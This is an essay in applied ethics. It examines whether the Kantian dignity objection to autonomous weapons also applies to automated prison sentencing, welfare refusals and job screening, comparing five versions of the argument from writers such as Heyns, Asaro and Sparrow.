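# Does the Kantian objection to killing by algorithm extend to other automated decisions about people?

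## What is the Kantian objection to being killed by a machine?

The Kantian objection to autonomous weapons is that killing a person on a machine's decision fails to respect that person as an end, however accurate or lawful the killing. It is named after Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. Lawyers, philosophers and campaigners have used it for more than a decade to argue against weapons that choose their own targets. Computers can also decide how long an offender stays in prison, who receives welfare benefits and who gets a job interview. If the objection holds against weapons, it may hold against some of these decisions too, unless something about killing limits it to war.

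### Persons, things and prices

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished things, which have only relative worth as means to what somebody wants, from persons, who have reason and exist as ends in themselves. He argued that this status limits what anyone may do with persons. This led him to the formula of humanity, the principle that everyone must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". "Humanity" here means roughly the capacity to set oneself goals and pursue them by reasoning.

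Kant's formula allows people to use one another, but not merely as a means. *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a passenger, who may use a taxi driver to get across town so long as the passenger behaves in a way the driver could agree to, for instance by paying the fare. Kant's own example of using someone merely as a means is a man short of money who borrows from an acquaintance and promises to pay it back, knowing that he never will. The lender cannot agree to this plan, because it works only while he is ignorant of it, so the borrower has treated him merely as a source of cash.

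The formula also requires people to treat one another as ends, and someone can fail to do this without using anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* cites Kant's example of contempt, which is wrong to express toward another person even if one is not using that person at all. The entry also describes a concert usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a small child about to fall from the balcony. On one account of what counts as using someone, the usher does not use the spectator, who is simply in the way and contributes nothing to the rescue. Enemy soldiers are usually in the way in the same sense, since an army that shoots them wants them gone and has no further use for them. So the complaint that a weapon treats them "merely as means" seems to misdescribe what happens, and the Kantian objection is stronger if it rests on the requirement to treat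 people as ends.

Kant also distinguished price from dignity. An equivalent can replace anything that has a price, as one day's labour can replace another, but whatever has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant thought that only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, have dignity. If he was right, a gain elsewhere cannot make up for a failure to respect somebody. For example, a surgeon may not take the organs of an unwilling donor to save five patients. In *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Ulgen (2017) draws the same contrast between Kantian ethics and the utilitarian case for autonomous weapons, which rests on costs, benefits and lives saved. Defenders of the weapons can fairly reply that the bystanders whom better aim would spare have dignity too, so an objector needs more than an appeal to dignity.

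Nobody loses this standing by behaving badly. Ulgen stresses that Kantian ethics covers wrongdoers, unlawful combatants and unjust enemies, because it depends on a person's capacity for rational conduct, not on what the person has done. Kantian ethics does still allow people to harm such people. Kant rejected the Golden Rule partly because a criminal could quote it against the judge who punishes him, so Kant evidently thought that a judge could punish a criminal and still treat him as an end.

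### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to the US Defense Department's, which Sharkey (2019) presents alongside two others in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. The International Committee of the Red Cross refers to weapons that can "independently select and attack targets", and Human Rights Watch adds that they do so without "meaningful human control". A drone whose pilot picks each target on a screen does not meet any of these definitions, however far away the pilot is. People also build, deploy and activate autonomous weapons, but they do not choose the individual who is killed, and they may not learn that this person existed until afterwards.

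States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and on 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a campaigner's account of the final night, says the word "elaborate" was used because Russia refused to accept "negotiate".

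### A lawful target, correctly identified

Critics have other complaints about autonomous weapons, and it is easy to run them together with the Kantian one.

Many critics fear that machines will hit the wrong people. The laws of war require attackers to tell fighters from civilians, and to spare fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Sharkey describes scenes that a human would understand but a machine might not, such as insurgents burying their dead or children forced to carry rifles. This is a serious worry, but it would weaken as the machines improved.

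Critics also fear that nobody will be held responsible for mistakes. A court cannot punish a weapon, and it may be unclear which human should be held responsible instead. A state could largely solve this problem by making the commander legally liable for whatever the weapon did. Such a law might be harsh on commanders, and it would not address the Kantian objection.

Two of the best-known objectors, Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the philosopher Peter Asaro, argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons even if the weapons could obey the laws of war. Heyns had several objections, including one about accountability, so to isolate the Kantian one it helps to imagine a killing to which none of the others apply.

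According to the Kantian objection, people who use an autonomous weapon to kill an enemy soldier wrong him in a way that a human sniper would not. The objection applies even if the weapon correctly identifies a soldier on his way to the front who is armed, has not surrendered, and may lawfully be killed. It applies even if no civilians are nearby, a commander has accepted full responsibility in advance, and a sniper in the same position would also have killed him.

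Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, collected some of the arguments for this objection in a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn wrote that programming a robot to kill a human treats a rational being "as if it were merely an object". Heyns called such killing "death by algorithm" and said it puts people on the same level as pests.

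Pop finds none of this convincing. Every weapon exists to injure or kill, and an air strike ends a person's capacity to run his own life as thoroughly as an autonomous weapon does. If dignity rests on that capacity, all weapons violate dignity equally. Pop also considers an older idea of dignity as high rank, which would be violated when a person is killed by something of lower rank. But then bacteria and wild animals that kill people would violate human dignity too, which is hard to believe.

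Both points seem right. The wrong cannot lie in the death itself, which is the same whoever decides on it, or in the machine's low rank. Unlike a bacterium, an autonomous weapon has people behind it, who arranged for a man to die without any of them thinking about him. If there is a wrong here, it is theirs, and it lies in how they made the decision. This answers Pop's criticism, but it also makes the objection hard to confine to war, because an official can decide a prison term or a pension in much the same way.

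### The argument in its simplest form

Objectors differ over the details, but most of what they say fits the following outline.

1. Every person has dignity, so anyone who inflicts a grave harm on a person must treat that person as an end.
2. Those who inflict a grave harm on a person treat that person as an end only if somebody who can recognise him or her as a person weighs the case first.
3. A machine cannot recognise anyone as a person.
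4. When people kill with an autonomous weapon, no human weighs the case of the individual who dies.
5. Therefore people who kill with an autonomous weapon fail to treat that individual as an end, and they do wrong even if the killing is lawful and accurate.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise is Kant's principle, limited to serious cases. The fourth follows almost directly from the definition of an autonomous weapon, although a commander might object that he considered the case of enemy soldiers in general before he activated it. Human Rights Watch has argued something close to the third premise, that an inanimate machine cannot respect the value of a life or understand what its loss means. Sharkey doubts that machines will ever be able to. Someone who expects that they will could accept the rest of the argument and regard the objection as temporary.

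The objection depends mostly on premise 2, which is not in Kant, who had no occasion to ask who or what must make the decision. Some objectors defend it by appealing to the reasons behind a decision, some to the relation between the person who decides and the person who suffers, and some to what the act expresses or to the chance of mercy. These defences may not all apply equally well to decisions outside war.

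Nothing in premise 2 mentions death. It refers to grave harm, and war has no monopoly on that.

### Sentences, benefits and jobs

Three other decisions make useful comparisons. In the first, a court has convicted a man of burglary and a program sets his prison term. In the second, software rejects a disability benefit claim from a woman who says she is too ill to work. In the third, a company's screening system rejects a job application before any recruiter has opened it.

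To match the soldier's case, each of these has to be free of other faults. So the burglar gets the sentence a careful judge would have given him, the woman does fall outside the rules, and the applicant is weaker than the people on the shortlist. None of them can complain about the result, only that nobody considered them. Most readers probably find that complaint much stronger in the burglar's case than in the applicant's, and it is hard to say why.

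All three are automated decisions if a computer system determines the outcome and no human considers the person's case. In practice, how much of the decision is left to the system varies, so it is useful to distinguish three degrees of automation.

| | The machine advises | The machine decides, subject to review | The machine decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Software marks a target and an operator chooses whether to fire | The weapon attacks unless an operator stops it | The weapon attacks and no operator can step in |
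| Prison sentence | A judge sees a suggested term and then sets the sentence | The program sets the term and a judge can change it | The program's term is final |
| Welfare benefit | An official reads the file along with a recommendation | Software refuses the claim and an official can reverse the refusal | Software refuses the claim and no official looks at it |
| Job application | A recruiter reads the applications with a score attached | Software rejects the applicant and a recruiter can reopen the case | Software rejects the applicant and nobody reads the application |

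Human review, in the middle column, means that a person with the power to change the machine's output examines it before or after it takes effect. The simple argument applies most clearly to the right-hand column. Premise 4 is false in the left-hand column, provided that the human actually weighs the case rather than just clicking through. The middle column is harder, because if nobody uses the power to step in, the person affected gets no more human consideration than they would without it. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon also covers part of this column, since a weapon that needs no further intervention may still allow it.

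Even if the objection succeeds against weapons, how far it extends is a good test of it. Kant's formula applies to minor matters as well as grave ones. It rules out a lying promise over a small loan as well as a large one, so the word "grave" in the premises needs its own defence. Without that word, the argument implies that a library computer that fines a late borrower morally wrongs the borrower, which hardly anyone believes. An objector who keeps the word has to say where gravity begins and why a human must weigh the case only from that point on. Anyone who finds the wider conclusions absurd has a reason to doubt premise 2, and so to doubt the case against the weapons.

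Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but argues that other weapons and technologies do too, so she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. The objection's wider reach could also count in its favour, because a principle that condemned only the technology its supporters already wanted to ban would seem designed to justify the ban.

Whether the objection extends beyond killing also matters to ordinary law, because far more people will apply for a job than will ever face an autonomous weapon. If it covers the burglar and the benefit claimant, they have a moral claim to a human decision even when the software is accurate and unbiased, and some data protection laws already recognise such a right in part. If it covers only killing, that legal right needs another justification, such as the risk of error, which might no longer hold if machines made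 few enough errors.

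## Which versions of the objection would also apply to courts, benefit offices and employers?

Objectors to autonomous weapons commonly give five reasons why a human must weigh a person's case before anyone does that person grave harm. Each reason produces its own version of the Kantian objection. Some versions would apply unchanged to a prison sentence or a rejected job application, whether or not their proponents intended this. Others depend on the fact that somebody dies. The simplest way to tell them apart is to list each version's premises and, if any of them involves death, check whether the argument still holds without it.

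A few arguments plainly apply only to war. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, for example, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins appeal to an agreement among combatants, and nobody has that kind of agreement with a benefit office. It is harder to tell whether the five versions below apply outside war.

### The object argument

Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, complains that an autonomous weapon reduces its targets to the ones and zeros of digital code. Dignity, on Heyns's account, forbids anyone to treat a human being as an object. An object may have value only as an instrument, which is how slavery and rape treat their victims, or it may have no value at all, which is how many massacres treat theirs. The argument comes to this:

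1. It is wrong to treat a person as an object, even in the course of doing something lawful.
2. A machine that decides what happens to a person handles that person only as data, and so as an object.
3. People who use an autonomous weapon let a machine decide whom to kill.
4. Therefore people who use an autonomous weapon do wrong.

Killing appears only in the argument's third line, which describes the weapon. If that line described a sentencing program or a screening system instead, the conclusion would still follow. Heyns's own comparisons support this, since neither slavery nor rape is a form of killing.

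If anything, the premise about data fits an office better than a battlefield. A weapon's sensors detect the heat and movement of a person's body, whereas a screening system may have only the form the applicant filled in.

Humans work from data too. A clerk who adds up points on a disability questionnaire never meets the claimant, and a gunner who fires at a grid reference never sees the people there. Handling someone as data cannot be wrong in itself, or most administration would be wrong. Heyns seems to agree, because he accepts that the problem of reducing humans to objects does not arise where people keep meaningful control over the weapon. He must mean that handling someone as data is wrong if nobody, at any stage, treats the person as more than data. That is a better premise, but it is still not limited to decisions that kill.

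Somebody could make death relevant again by arguing that sorting a person's data amounts to treating him as an object only when everything he has is at stake, as in slavery or a massacre. The objection would then no longer condemn every online form. It would probably still cover the burglar, whose whole life the prison takes over for some years, but it would not apply to the employer. This extra premise would need its own defence, however.

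### The interpersonal argument

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in his 1972 essay "War and Massacre" that the limits on whom soldiers may attack, and how, rest on a respect that enemies owe each other even while they fight. *Robots and Respect* (Sparrow 2016) quotes the essay's central requirement, that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject" and should "manifest an attitude to him ...". Sparrow, a philosopher who founded a campaign group against robotic weapons with Asaro and two others, says more simply that we have to maintain an interpersonal relationship with other people, including those we are trying to kill.

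1. Whoever intentionally does something to another person must aim it at that individual as a person.
2. Only a person can aim an act at somebody in this way.
3. When people use an autonomous weapon, nobody aims at the individual who dies.
4. Therefore people who use an autonomous weapon do wrong.

This is the widest of the five versions. Its first premise covers whatever anyone intentionally does to anyone, so it applies to insults and evictions as well as shootings. Nagel was writing about war, but his wording isn't limited to war or even to serious harm.

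Sparrow thinks the third premise is the weak point. Unless a robot is itself a moral agent, it may be only a tool that the officer who releases it uses to kill people. The officer does not know who will die, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates or lays a mine. If those weapons allow a relationship between killer and killed, it is unclear why an autonomous weapon would not. Sparrow does not think this settles the matter, because the more a weapon's defenders praise it for making complex decisions without human help, the harder it is to believe that it merely passes on the officer's intention.

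A minister who adopts benefit software could also reply that he is dealing with each claimant by means of a tool. This reply is weaker in a criminal court. An officer can intend to kill whoever is in a column of trucks, which is at least an intention about those people. But a sentence should respond to what a particular offender did, and the officials who approved a sentencing program knew nothing about that offence. Sentencing is also very clearly an act that one person directs at another, since the judge addresses the offender directly, often face to face.

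Hiring raises a different difficulty, because the company intends to hire somebody else and turns an applicant down as a by-product. If 300 people apply for one post, it sounds odd to say that the company has done something to the 299 it rejects. An objector would have to argue that passing somebody over counts as doing something to that person.

The benefit claimant falls somewhere between the two. The office sends its refusal to her and nobody else, so it certainly does something to her. But Nagel contrasts an attitude to the person with an attitude to the situation, and an eligibility decision should be about her situation. An official who let sympathy or dislike settle the claim would be doing the job badly. If Nagel's requirement applies to welfare decisions at all, many of those made by human officials fail it too.

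### The right-reasons argument

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser proposed a version of the objection whose main premise is about death. Dombrovszki (2021), who disagrees with them, quotes their argument in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people have a duty "to act for the right reasons in deciding matters of life and death".

1. Whoever decides a matter of life and death must act for the right reasons, which include moral ones.
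2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
4. Therefore it is wrong to leave the decision to an autonomous weapon.

The limit to life and death is deliberate. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a later reply in the journal *Res Publica*, repeats it when restating the argument. Dombrovszki explains that Purves and his two co-authors wanted an objection that would rule out the weapons but not other autonomous machines, such as driverless cars. They started from a rule of just war theory, which concerns when and how it is right to fight. Under this rule, a state that goes to war must have a just cause and fight for the sake of that cause. They extended the rule from governments to soldiers, so that each soldier has to act for the right reasons throughout the war.

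To support this, they describe a soldier who is a sociopath. He does not see harm to others as a reason against doing something, though he takes no pleasure in hurting people. When a neighbouring state invades his country, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers without ever breaking the laws of war. He is good at it because the harm does not trouble him. They argue that anyone who finds it wrong to send such a man into battle should find it just as wrong to send an autonomous weapon.

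Suppose the same man is the judge in the burglar's case, and he passes the sentence a careful colleague would have passed, but without regarding years in a cell as bad for the burglar. This seems disturbing in much the same way. Fewer people would be troubled if he were a benefits official, though the woman whose claim he refused might well mind if she found out. Hardly anybody would be troubled if he were a recruiter, because a company looking for an accountant needs to know who can do accounts, and it can find that out without thinking about morality.

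If the example shows that killing calls for moral reasons, it seems to show the same about imprisonment. An objector who wants to limit the objection to killing has to explain why what is wrong in the soldier is acceptable in the judge.

It is less certain how much the soldier's story shows about machines. Readers may dislike him partly because they fear what he would do under worse orders, even though the story rules this out. They may also blame him for not caring about other people as he ought to, and a machine has no duty to care. Only the unease that is left once this fear and blame are set aside counts against a weapon or a sentencing program, and people may differ over how much is left.

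Another reply comes from a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) argues that a machine incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. This reply is stronger for hiring than for war, because people mainly want a recruiter's motives to be free of prejudice, and software has no motives. It can still reproduce the prejudices of the people whose past decisions it learned from. The reply is weaker for judges, because people want a judge to take the prisoner's suffering seriously as well as to be free of malice.

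### The message argument

Sparrow ultimately bases his objection on what people take killing by an autonomous weapon to mean, rather than on the interpersonal argument. Even if an officer who releases such a weapon has a relationship with the people it kills, he argues, that meaning makes it a relationship of disrespect. He compares such killing to the mistreatment of corpses. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, yet people widely regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but much less over whether one may show contempt for the enemy's dead.

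1. It is wrong to treat people in a way that expresses contempt for their humanity.
2. What an act expresses depends partly on what people generally take it to mean.
3. People generally take sending a machine to kill someone as an expression of contempt for the value of that person's life.
4. Therefore it is wrong to send a machine to kill someone.

The third premise mentions death, but it is a claim about public opinion. Sparrow supports it with a survey that found high levels of hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. Extending the argument to other decisions would require similar evidence about robots that sentence offenders or refuse pensions, and evidence from one country might not hold in a neighbouring one.

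In criminal courts, evidence that people see automation as demeaning would probably not be hard to find. Many courts make sentencing a ceremony in which the judge wears a robe, the convicted man stands, and the judge tells him his sentence and the reasons for it. If a clerk handed him a printout instead, a lot of people would see it as an insult. An automatic letter from a benefit office seems more ordinary, and motorists have long put up with fines that begin with a speed camera. Job applicants who expect software to screen their applications first may resent it without taking it as a statement about their worth as human beings.

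This is awkward because, if the wrong depends on what people take an act to mean, a government could end the wrong by repeating the act until everybody got used to it. The burglar would then have a claim to a human judge only while people were still shocked by the use of a machine.

Some people may oppose autonomous weapons because they expect accidents or oppose war, so a survey that finds hostility does not show that people perceive contempt. Even a firm convention of respect may give only a weak reason for action. It is rude to wear boots into a house where guests take off their shoes, but a paramedic should not stop at the door to unlace hers. If autonomous weapons spared large numbers of civilians, or if a sentencing program ended the habit of giving harsher terms to one ethnic group, those benefits might likewise outweigh the public's sense of insult.

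Sparrow could answer that contempt for someone's humanity is far worse than bad manners, and the comparison with corpses supports this answer. But his argument would then depend mostly on the claim that machine killing fails to respect the person, whatever the public thinks, and that claim has to come from one of the other versions of the objection.

### The mercy argument

Heyns argues that autonomous weapons would remove the second of two tests that an attack must now pass: it must be lawful, and a human being must also think it warranted in the particular case. Someone applying the second test may conclude that "It's lawful, but it's awful" and hold fire. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who caught up with a badly damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety.

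In *Programmed to Obey*, the international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) rest their whole moral case on a soldier's freedom not to attack. They are willing to assume that autonomous weapons will be more precise than soldiers and better at obeying the law, but they worry that machines would systematically use force to the full extent that the law allows. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not oblige them to, and Shany and Shereshevsky argue that this freedom to refrain is fundamental to human dignity.

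1. Where rules permit a grave harm without requiring it, the person who would suffer it has a claim to a decision-maker who could choose to hold back.
2. A machine that applies the rules cannot choose to hold back.
3. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy soldiers but do not require it.
4. Therefore people who leave such killing to an autonomous weapon wrong those it kills.

A soldier's commander may order him to fire, so his freedom to spare an enemy is narrower in practice than in law. An engineer might try to build restraint into a weapon by making it hold fire, say, one time in fifty. That could spare more lives than soldiers' mercy ever has, but nobody would have considered a particular enemy and decided to let him go. If this still seems to leave something out, the argument cannot only be about how many people survive.

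The general premise refers only to grave harm, so it is not limited to killing. Shany and Shereshevsky describe the demand for human control as covering decisions that may take life or cause "serious harm to other fundamental human rights". The premise also includes a permission, so the argument works only where the decision-maker is free to do otherwise.

Judges usually have that freedom. The law gives them a range, and a judge can go to the bottom of it for a reason that no guideline foresaw. If the law fixes the sentence, the judge has no mercy to exercise and a program takes none away. (Heyns would not regard that as a defence of the program, since he likens autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty and rejects both.)

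Heyns also argues that people attacked by a machine cannot even hope to appeal to the enemy's humanity, though he concedes that in modern warfare many of them have no real chance to do so anyway. This argument about hope is stronger in court than in war, because the burglar can ask the judge for leniency in person and sometimes he will get it.

The objection that algorithms cannot show mercy hardly applies to benefits. The law normally requires an official to refuse a claimant who falls outside the rules, however sorry he feels for her. Software that applies the same rules therefore removes no chance for mercy. An objector could add that officials ought to have some discretion, or could limit the argument to payments that are already discretionary, such as hardship grants.

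An employer, by contrast, is free to hire a weaker candidate out of kindness. But a recruiter who takes pity on one applicant has to reject another, whereas a pilot who spares a bomber's crew does not have to shoot down another bomber in its place. A right to a recruiter who might show mercy would therefore put better candidates at risk of losing the job to someone the recruiter pitied.

### Asaro and Heyns on machine judges

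Nobody had to push the best-known objectors into talking about courts. They brought up the subject themselves, and they went a long way.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, writes mainly about the right to life, but he suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated decisions that override or deny other human rights. His examples include arrest, detention, deportation, eviction, foreclosure and the denial of healthcare. He is firmer in a later section, "Justice cannot be automated", where he writes that when a state determines the human rights of an individual, "the ultimate agents and officials of the state must themselves be human". He argues that nobody should accept an automated system as a replacement for them, however well it performs.

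Asaro argues for part of this. Laws are always incomplete, so someone has to judge whether a rule suits the case. He takes the right to due process to be essentially a right to question the rules and their application, and to appeal to human reason and understanding. He claims that computers cannot make legal judgments, because these involve drawing insight from contradictory points of view, which no known system could do. That was reasonable in 2012, but language models can now set out the opposing sides of a legal dispute at length and weigh them against each other, so the argument is much weaker. Asaro adds that most attempts to automate administrative justice had made it worse, but better software would resolve that complaint too.

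Asaro also makes a claim that does not depend on the limits of computers. He writes that human judgment is "constitutive" of justice, which means that a system without it would not be a system of justice at all. His reason is that any system of justice that applies to humans must rely on human reason. This nearly restates the claim, and it does not explain why a fair and accurate program could not do justice. He says that one could defend the principle on moral as well as legal grounds, but he does not do so in this passage.

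However, Asaro's principle draws a clearer boundary than the simple argument, which depends on the vague word "grave". His principle depends on who is deciding and what kind of right is at stake. It covers the burglar, because the state is taking away his liberty. It probably also covers the benefit claimant, because Asaro includes the rights in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, and social security is one of them. It does not cover the job applicant, because a private company is not the state and nobody has a human right to a particular job.

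Heyns is more emphatic about courts but gives less argument. He calls it "unthinkable, even in the most authoritarian regime" that computers should take final responsibility for a death sentence or even a prison term. In his view, computers may inform a judge, but the judge has to make the value judgments. Even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a human judge's, he suggests, people would still not regard them as justice, and he concludes that justice is "ultimately a strictly human affair."

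In this passage, Heyns reports what people accept and guesses that better computers would not change their minds. Such reports have some value in ethics, and Heyns uses this one well. He suggests that because people already refuse to let machines judge, they have reason to refuse to let machines kill. But he therefore starts from the assumption that machine judges are wrong, rather than deriving it from the case against weapons. A reader who is unsure about sentencing by algorithm will find nothing here to resolve that doubt, and will also have less reason to accept his conclusion about war.

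Elsewhere in the same article, Heyns argues in the other direction, from killing to lesser decisions. He observes that algorithms already influence decisions on tax, credit and social benefits, and he sees autonomous weapons as the starkest form of a general question about handing power to machines. He asks why, if machines may kill, they should not take almost any other decision. This is a fair warning, but it does not show that a ban on machine killing would have to cover lesser decisions too. Someone can consistently think that a machine may reject a pension claim but may not shoot anybody.

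Heyns ends by proposing human control as a guiding principle for artificial intelligence in general. His best support for this has little to do with any of the five versions of the objection. He says that since the Enlightenment, those who hold power have had to give reasons for what they do and answer for departures from the rules, and that algorithms threaten to make power anonymous again. This argument applies better to a benefit office than to a battlefield, because a claimant can expect the office to explain its refusal, whereas soldiers do not expect the enemy to give them reasons before opening fire.

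### "Digital dehumanisation"

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 organisations that Human Rights Watch helped to found, uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for what it says autonomous weapons and everyday automated decisions have in common. It places both on a single scale, with autonomous weapons at the far end.

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which Human Rights Watch produced with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, uses the same term in arguing for a treaty. It gives two reasons for thinking that autonomous weapons violate dignity. The first, which Human Rights Watch had given before, is that a machine cannot respect the value of a life. This reason is specific to killing. The second is that the weapons would dehumanise their targets by relying on algorithms that reduce people to data points. This is the object argument, and it would apply equally to software that rejects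 a disability claim.

The treaty that Human Rights Watch wants is much narrower than the language used to argue for it. It would require meaningful human control over the use of force, in policing as well as in war, and ban autonomous weapons that operate without such control. It would also ban any autonomous weapons that target people, because these select them using "target profiles", which are stand-ins such as weight, heat or sound. The treaty would not cover courts, benefit offices or employers unless somebody used force. There may be good tactical reasons for this, since a treaty covering every kind of automated decision would never get signed. But it means the campaigners offer a remedy for only the extreme case of the general problem they describe.

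Two acts can lie on the same scale even if only one of them is wrong. A nudge on a crowded train lies on the same scale as a beating, but most people forgive the nudge at once. To condemn the automatic refusal of a benefit claim, the campaigners would need to say where on the scale wrongdoing begins. Otherwise they would have to hold that reducing people to data is always wrong, and then address the example of the clerk and her questionnaire.

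### The five versions and the three cases

The table applies the five versions of the objection to the burglar, the benefit claimant and the job applicant, assuming that a machine decides alone and correctly. "Carries over" means that the premises still fit when the description of the weapon is replaced with a description of the software, not that the premises are true.

All five versions of the objection apply to the burglar, although two need an addition and the mercy argument requires a judge with some discretion. Only the object argument applies to the applicant without an addition, and it relies on a premise about data that is hard to keep from applying to human clerks too.

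| Version | Is death in the premises? | Prison sentence | Refusal of a welfare benefit | Rejection of a job application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object argument | Only in the description of the weapon | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |
| Interpersonal argument | Only in the description of the weapon | Carries over | Carries over, but counts against much human administration too | Needs a further premise: that passing someone over is doing something to that person |
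| Right-reasons argument | Yes, in the main premise | Needs a further premise: that taking away liberty also calls for moral reasons | Needs a further premise: that refusing support also calls for moral reasons | Fails: a sound hiring decision need not rest on moral reasons |
| Message argument | Yes, in the claim about public opinion | Needs a further premise: that people take a machine's sentence as contempt | Needs a further premise: that people take a machine's refusal as contempt | Needs a further premise: that people take a machine's rejection as contempt, which is harder to show |
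| Mercy argument | Only in the description of what the laws of war permit | Carries over where the judge has discretion | Fails where the law requires refusal; carries over to discretionary payments if losing them is a grave harm | Fails: sparing one applicant means rejecting another |

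## What could make killing a special case?

Somebody who wants to condemn autonomous weapons but not sentencing software has to find something about killing that changes the argument. Perhaps death only makes the same wrong graver. In that case, officials who leave a prison term to a machine also wrong the prisoner, though less badly, and a government has to weigh his complaint against whatever the software achieves. Or perhaps killing on a machine's decision is a different wrong, which a prison sentence cannot involve, and the prisoner may have no complaint.

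### What death takes away

Nobody can undo a death, whereas a court can release a man it has wrongly imprisoned and a benefit office can pay arrears. This is a good reason to take more care over killing than over other decisions. But people take care to avoid mistakes, and the soldier in the Kantian example is a lawful target whom the weapon has correctly identified. No later discovery would give anyone a reason to wish the decision undone. If machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, the permanence of death would count in favour of using machines.

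Other losses are permanent too. A man released after twelve years in prison regains his freedom but not those years, and a woman who loses her home because an office wrongly stopped her payments may never get it back.

A better argument is that killing leaves nobody to answer to afterwards. Officials who seriously harm someone usually owe him reasons, a hearing if he disputes them, and compensation if he turns out to be right. The burglar can ask for all of this from his cell, which a dead person cannot do. An objector could therefore relax the premise that a human must weigh the case first, and require only that a human weigh it at some point. A judge can still weigh the burglar's case next month, but someone has to weigh the soldier's before the weapon fires.

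This difference is real, and it explains why review after the event might satisfy a prisoner but could do nothing for a dead man. The burglar still has a complaint, though, if no human ever looks at his case. The argument also fits war rather badly. A human sniper does not explain himself or hear appeals before he fires, and armies owe no compensation for lawfully killing enemy soldiers. A soldier who is killed does not lose a hearing that he had a right to. The argument works much better for a prisoner on death row, who does have that right.

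In Kantian terms, killing differs from other harms because it destroys a person's capacity to have aims, which Kant asked people to respect. Prison frustrates many of a man's aims for a time, but he can still study, write to his children or plan what he will do when he gets out. As Pop pointed out, though, a sniper destroys the capacity to have aims just as thoroughly as an algorithm does. So far, this difference explains why killing is grave but not who should decide on it.

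The missing step might concern what the decision-maker can understand. Michael Haiden, a doctoral researcher in ethics, suggests in *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (2025) that critics of autonomous weapons are troubled by machines' lack of consciousness, not by any inability to think. He argues that a machine might deliberate at length about how to preserve life but could not feel the weight of ending one. Skerker and colleagues add that adults grasp what a life is worth partly because they know they will die and have projects of their own to lose. If all this is right, a machine does not understand what it takes from the people it kills. It also does not understand what eight years in a cell take from a prisoner, because it has no youth of its own to lose. Its lack of understanding would be an objection in both cases, and a stronger one where the loss is greater.

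Haiden doubts that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity just because the machine lacks consciousness, even in war. He imagines a newspaper that sends a critic with no feeling for music to review a piano recital. The pianist might feel snubbed, or he might be glad to have a widely read reviewer who will help his career. Haiden concludes that what the act expresses depends on which aspect of it people focus on.

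Heyns tries another way of separating killing from other harms. He compares a life to a story, in which the ending matters more than its share of the length would suggest, and argues that being killed by a machine is a different ending from being killed by a human. He notes that even where international law tolerates the death penalty, it forbids certain methods, such as stoning. This supports the idea that people can have a complaint about how they die as well as about dying. But stoning adds pain and humiliation, and Heyns concedes that a rocket kills in the same way whether a human or a machine launched it.

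### Harm by design

Self-driving cars sometimes kill people, and their software may have to choose between swerving and braking when either could be fatal. Heyns regards these cars as very different from autonomous weapons, because engineers design cars to avoid harm and weapons to inflict it. The distinction lets an objector condemn the weapons without condemning cars or surgical robots.

The distinction seems sound, but it has little to do with death. Prison is also harm by design, because punishment is meant to be unwelcome. A sentencing program is therefore like the weapon, while benefit software and screening systems are like the car. The benefits office wants to keep its money for people who qualify, and the company wants a good accountant. Neither would mind if the person it turned down found help or work elsewhere.

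Heyns does not himself stick to the distinction between intended and incidental deaths. He says that an autonomous weapon reduces its targets to objects, and that this is "even more clearly the case" for those who die incidentally. If bystanders' deaths count against a weapon, he needs a further reason why a pedestrian's death does not count against a self-driving car. He could reply that an army accepts bystanders' deaths in order to carry out an attack that is meant to kill, while a car maker is only trying to transport people.

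### The combatants' agreement

Skerker and colleagues argue that killing in war is a special case because of something about war, rather than because someone dies. They begin by asking why soldiers may kill one another at all. Ordinarily everyone has a claim-right against attack, which means other people have a duty not to attack them.

1. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries, because such institutions protect people's rights.
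2. Supporting an institution sometimes means giving up a claim-right so that its officials can do their work. That is why police who follow the rules can arrest a suspect without wronging him.
3. In war, soldiers on each side give up their right against attack, but only to enemy combatants who follow the rules of war. In return they gain permission to attack those combatants.
4. Nobody can give up such a right to something that is incapable of having duties.
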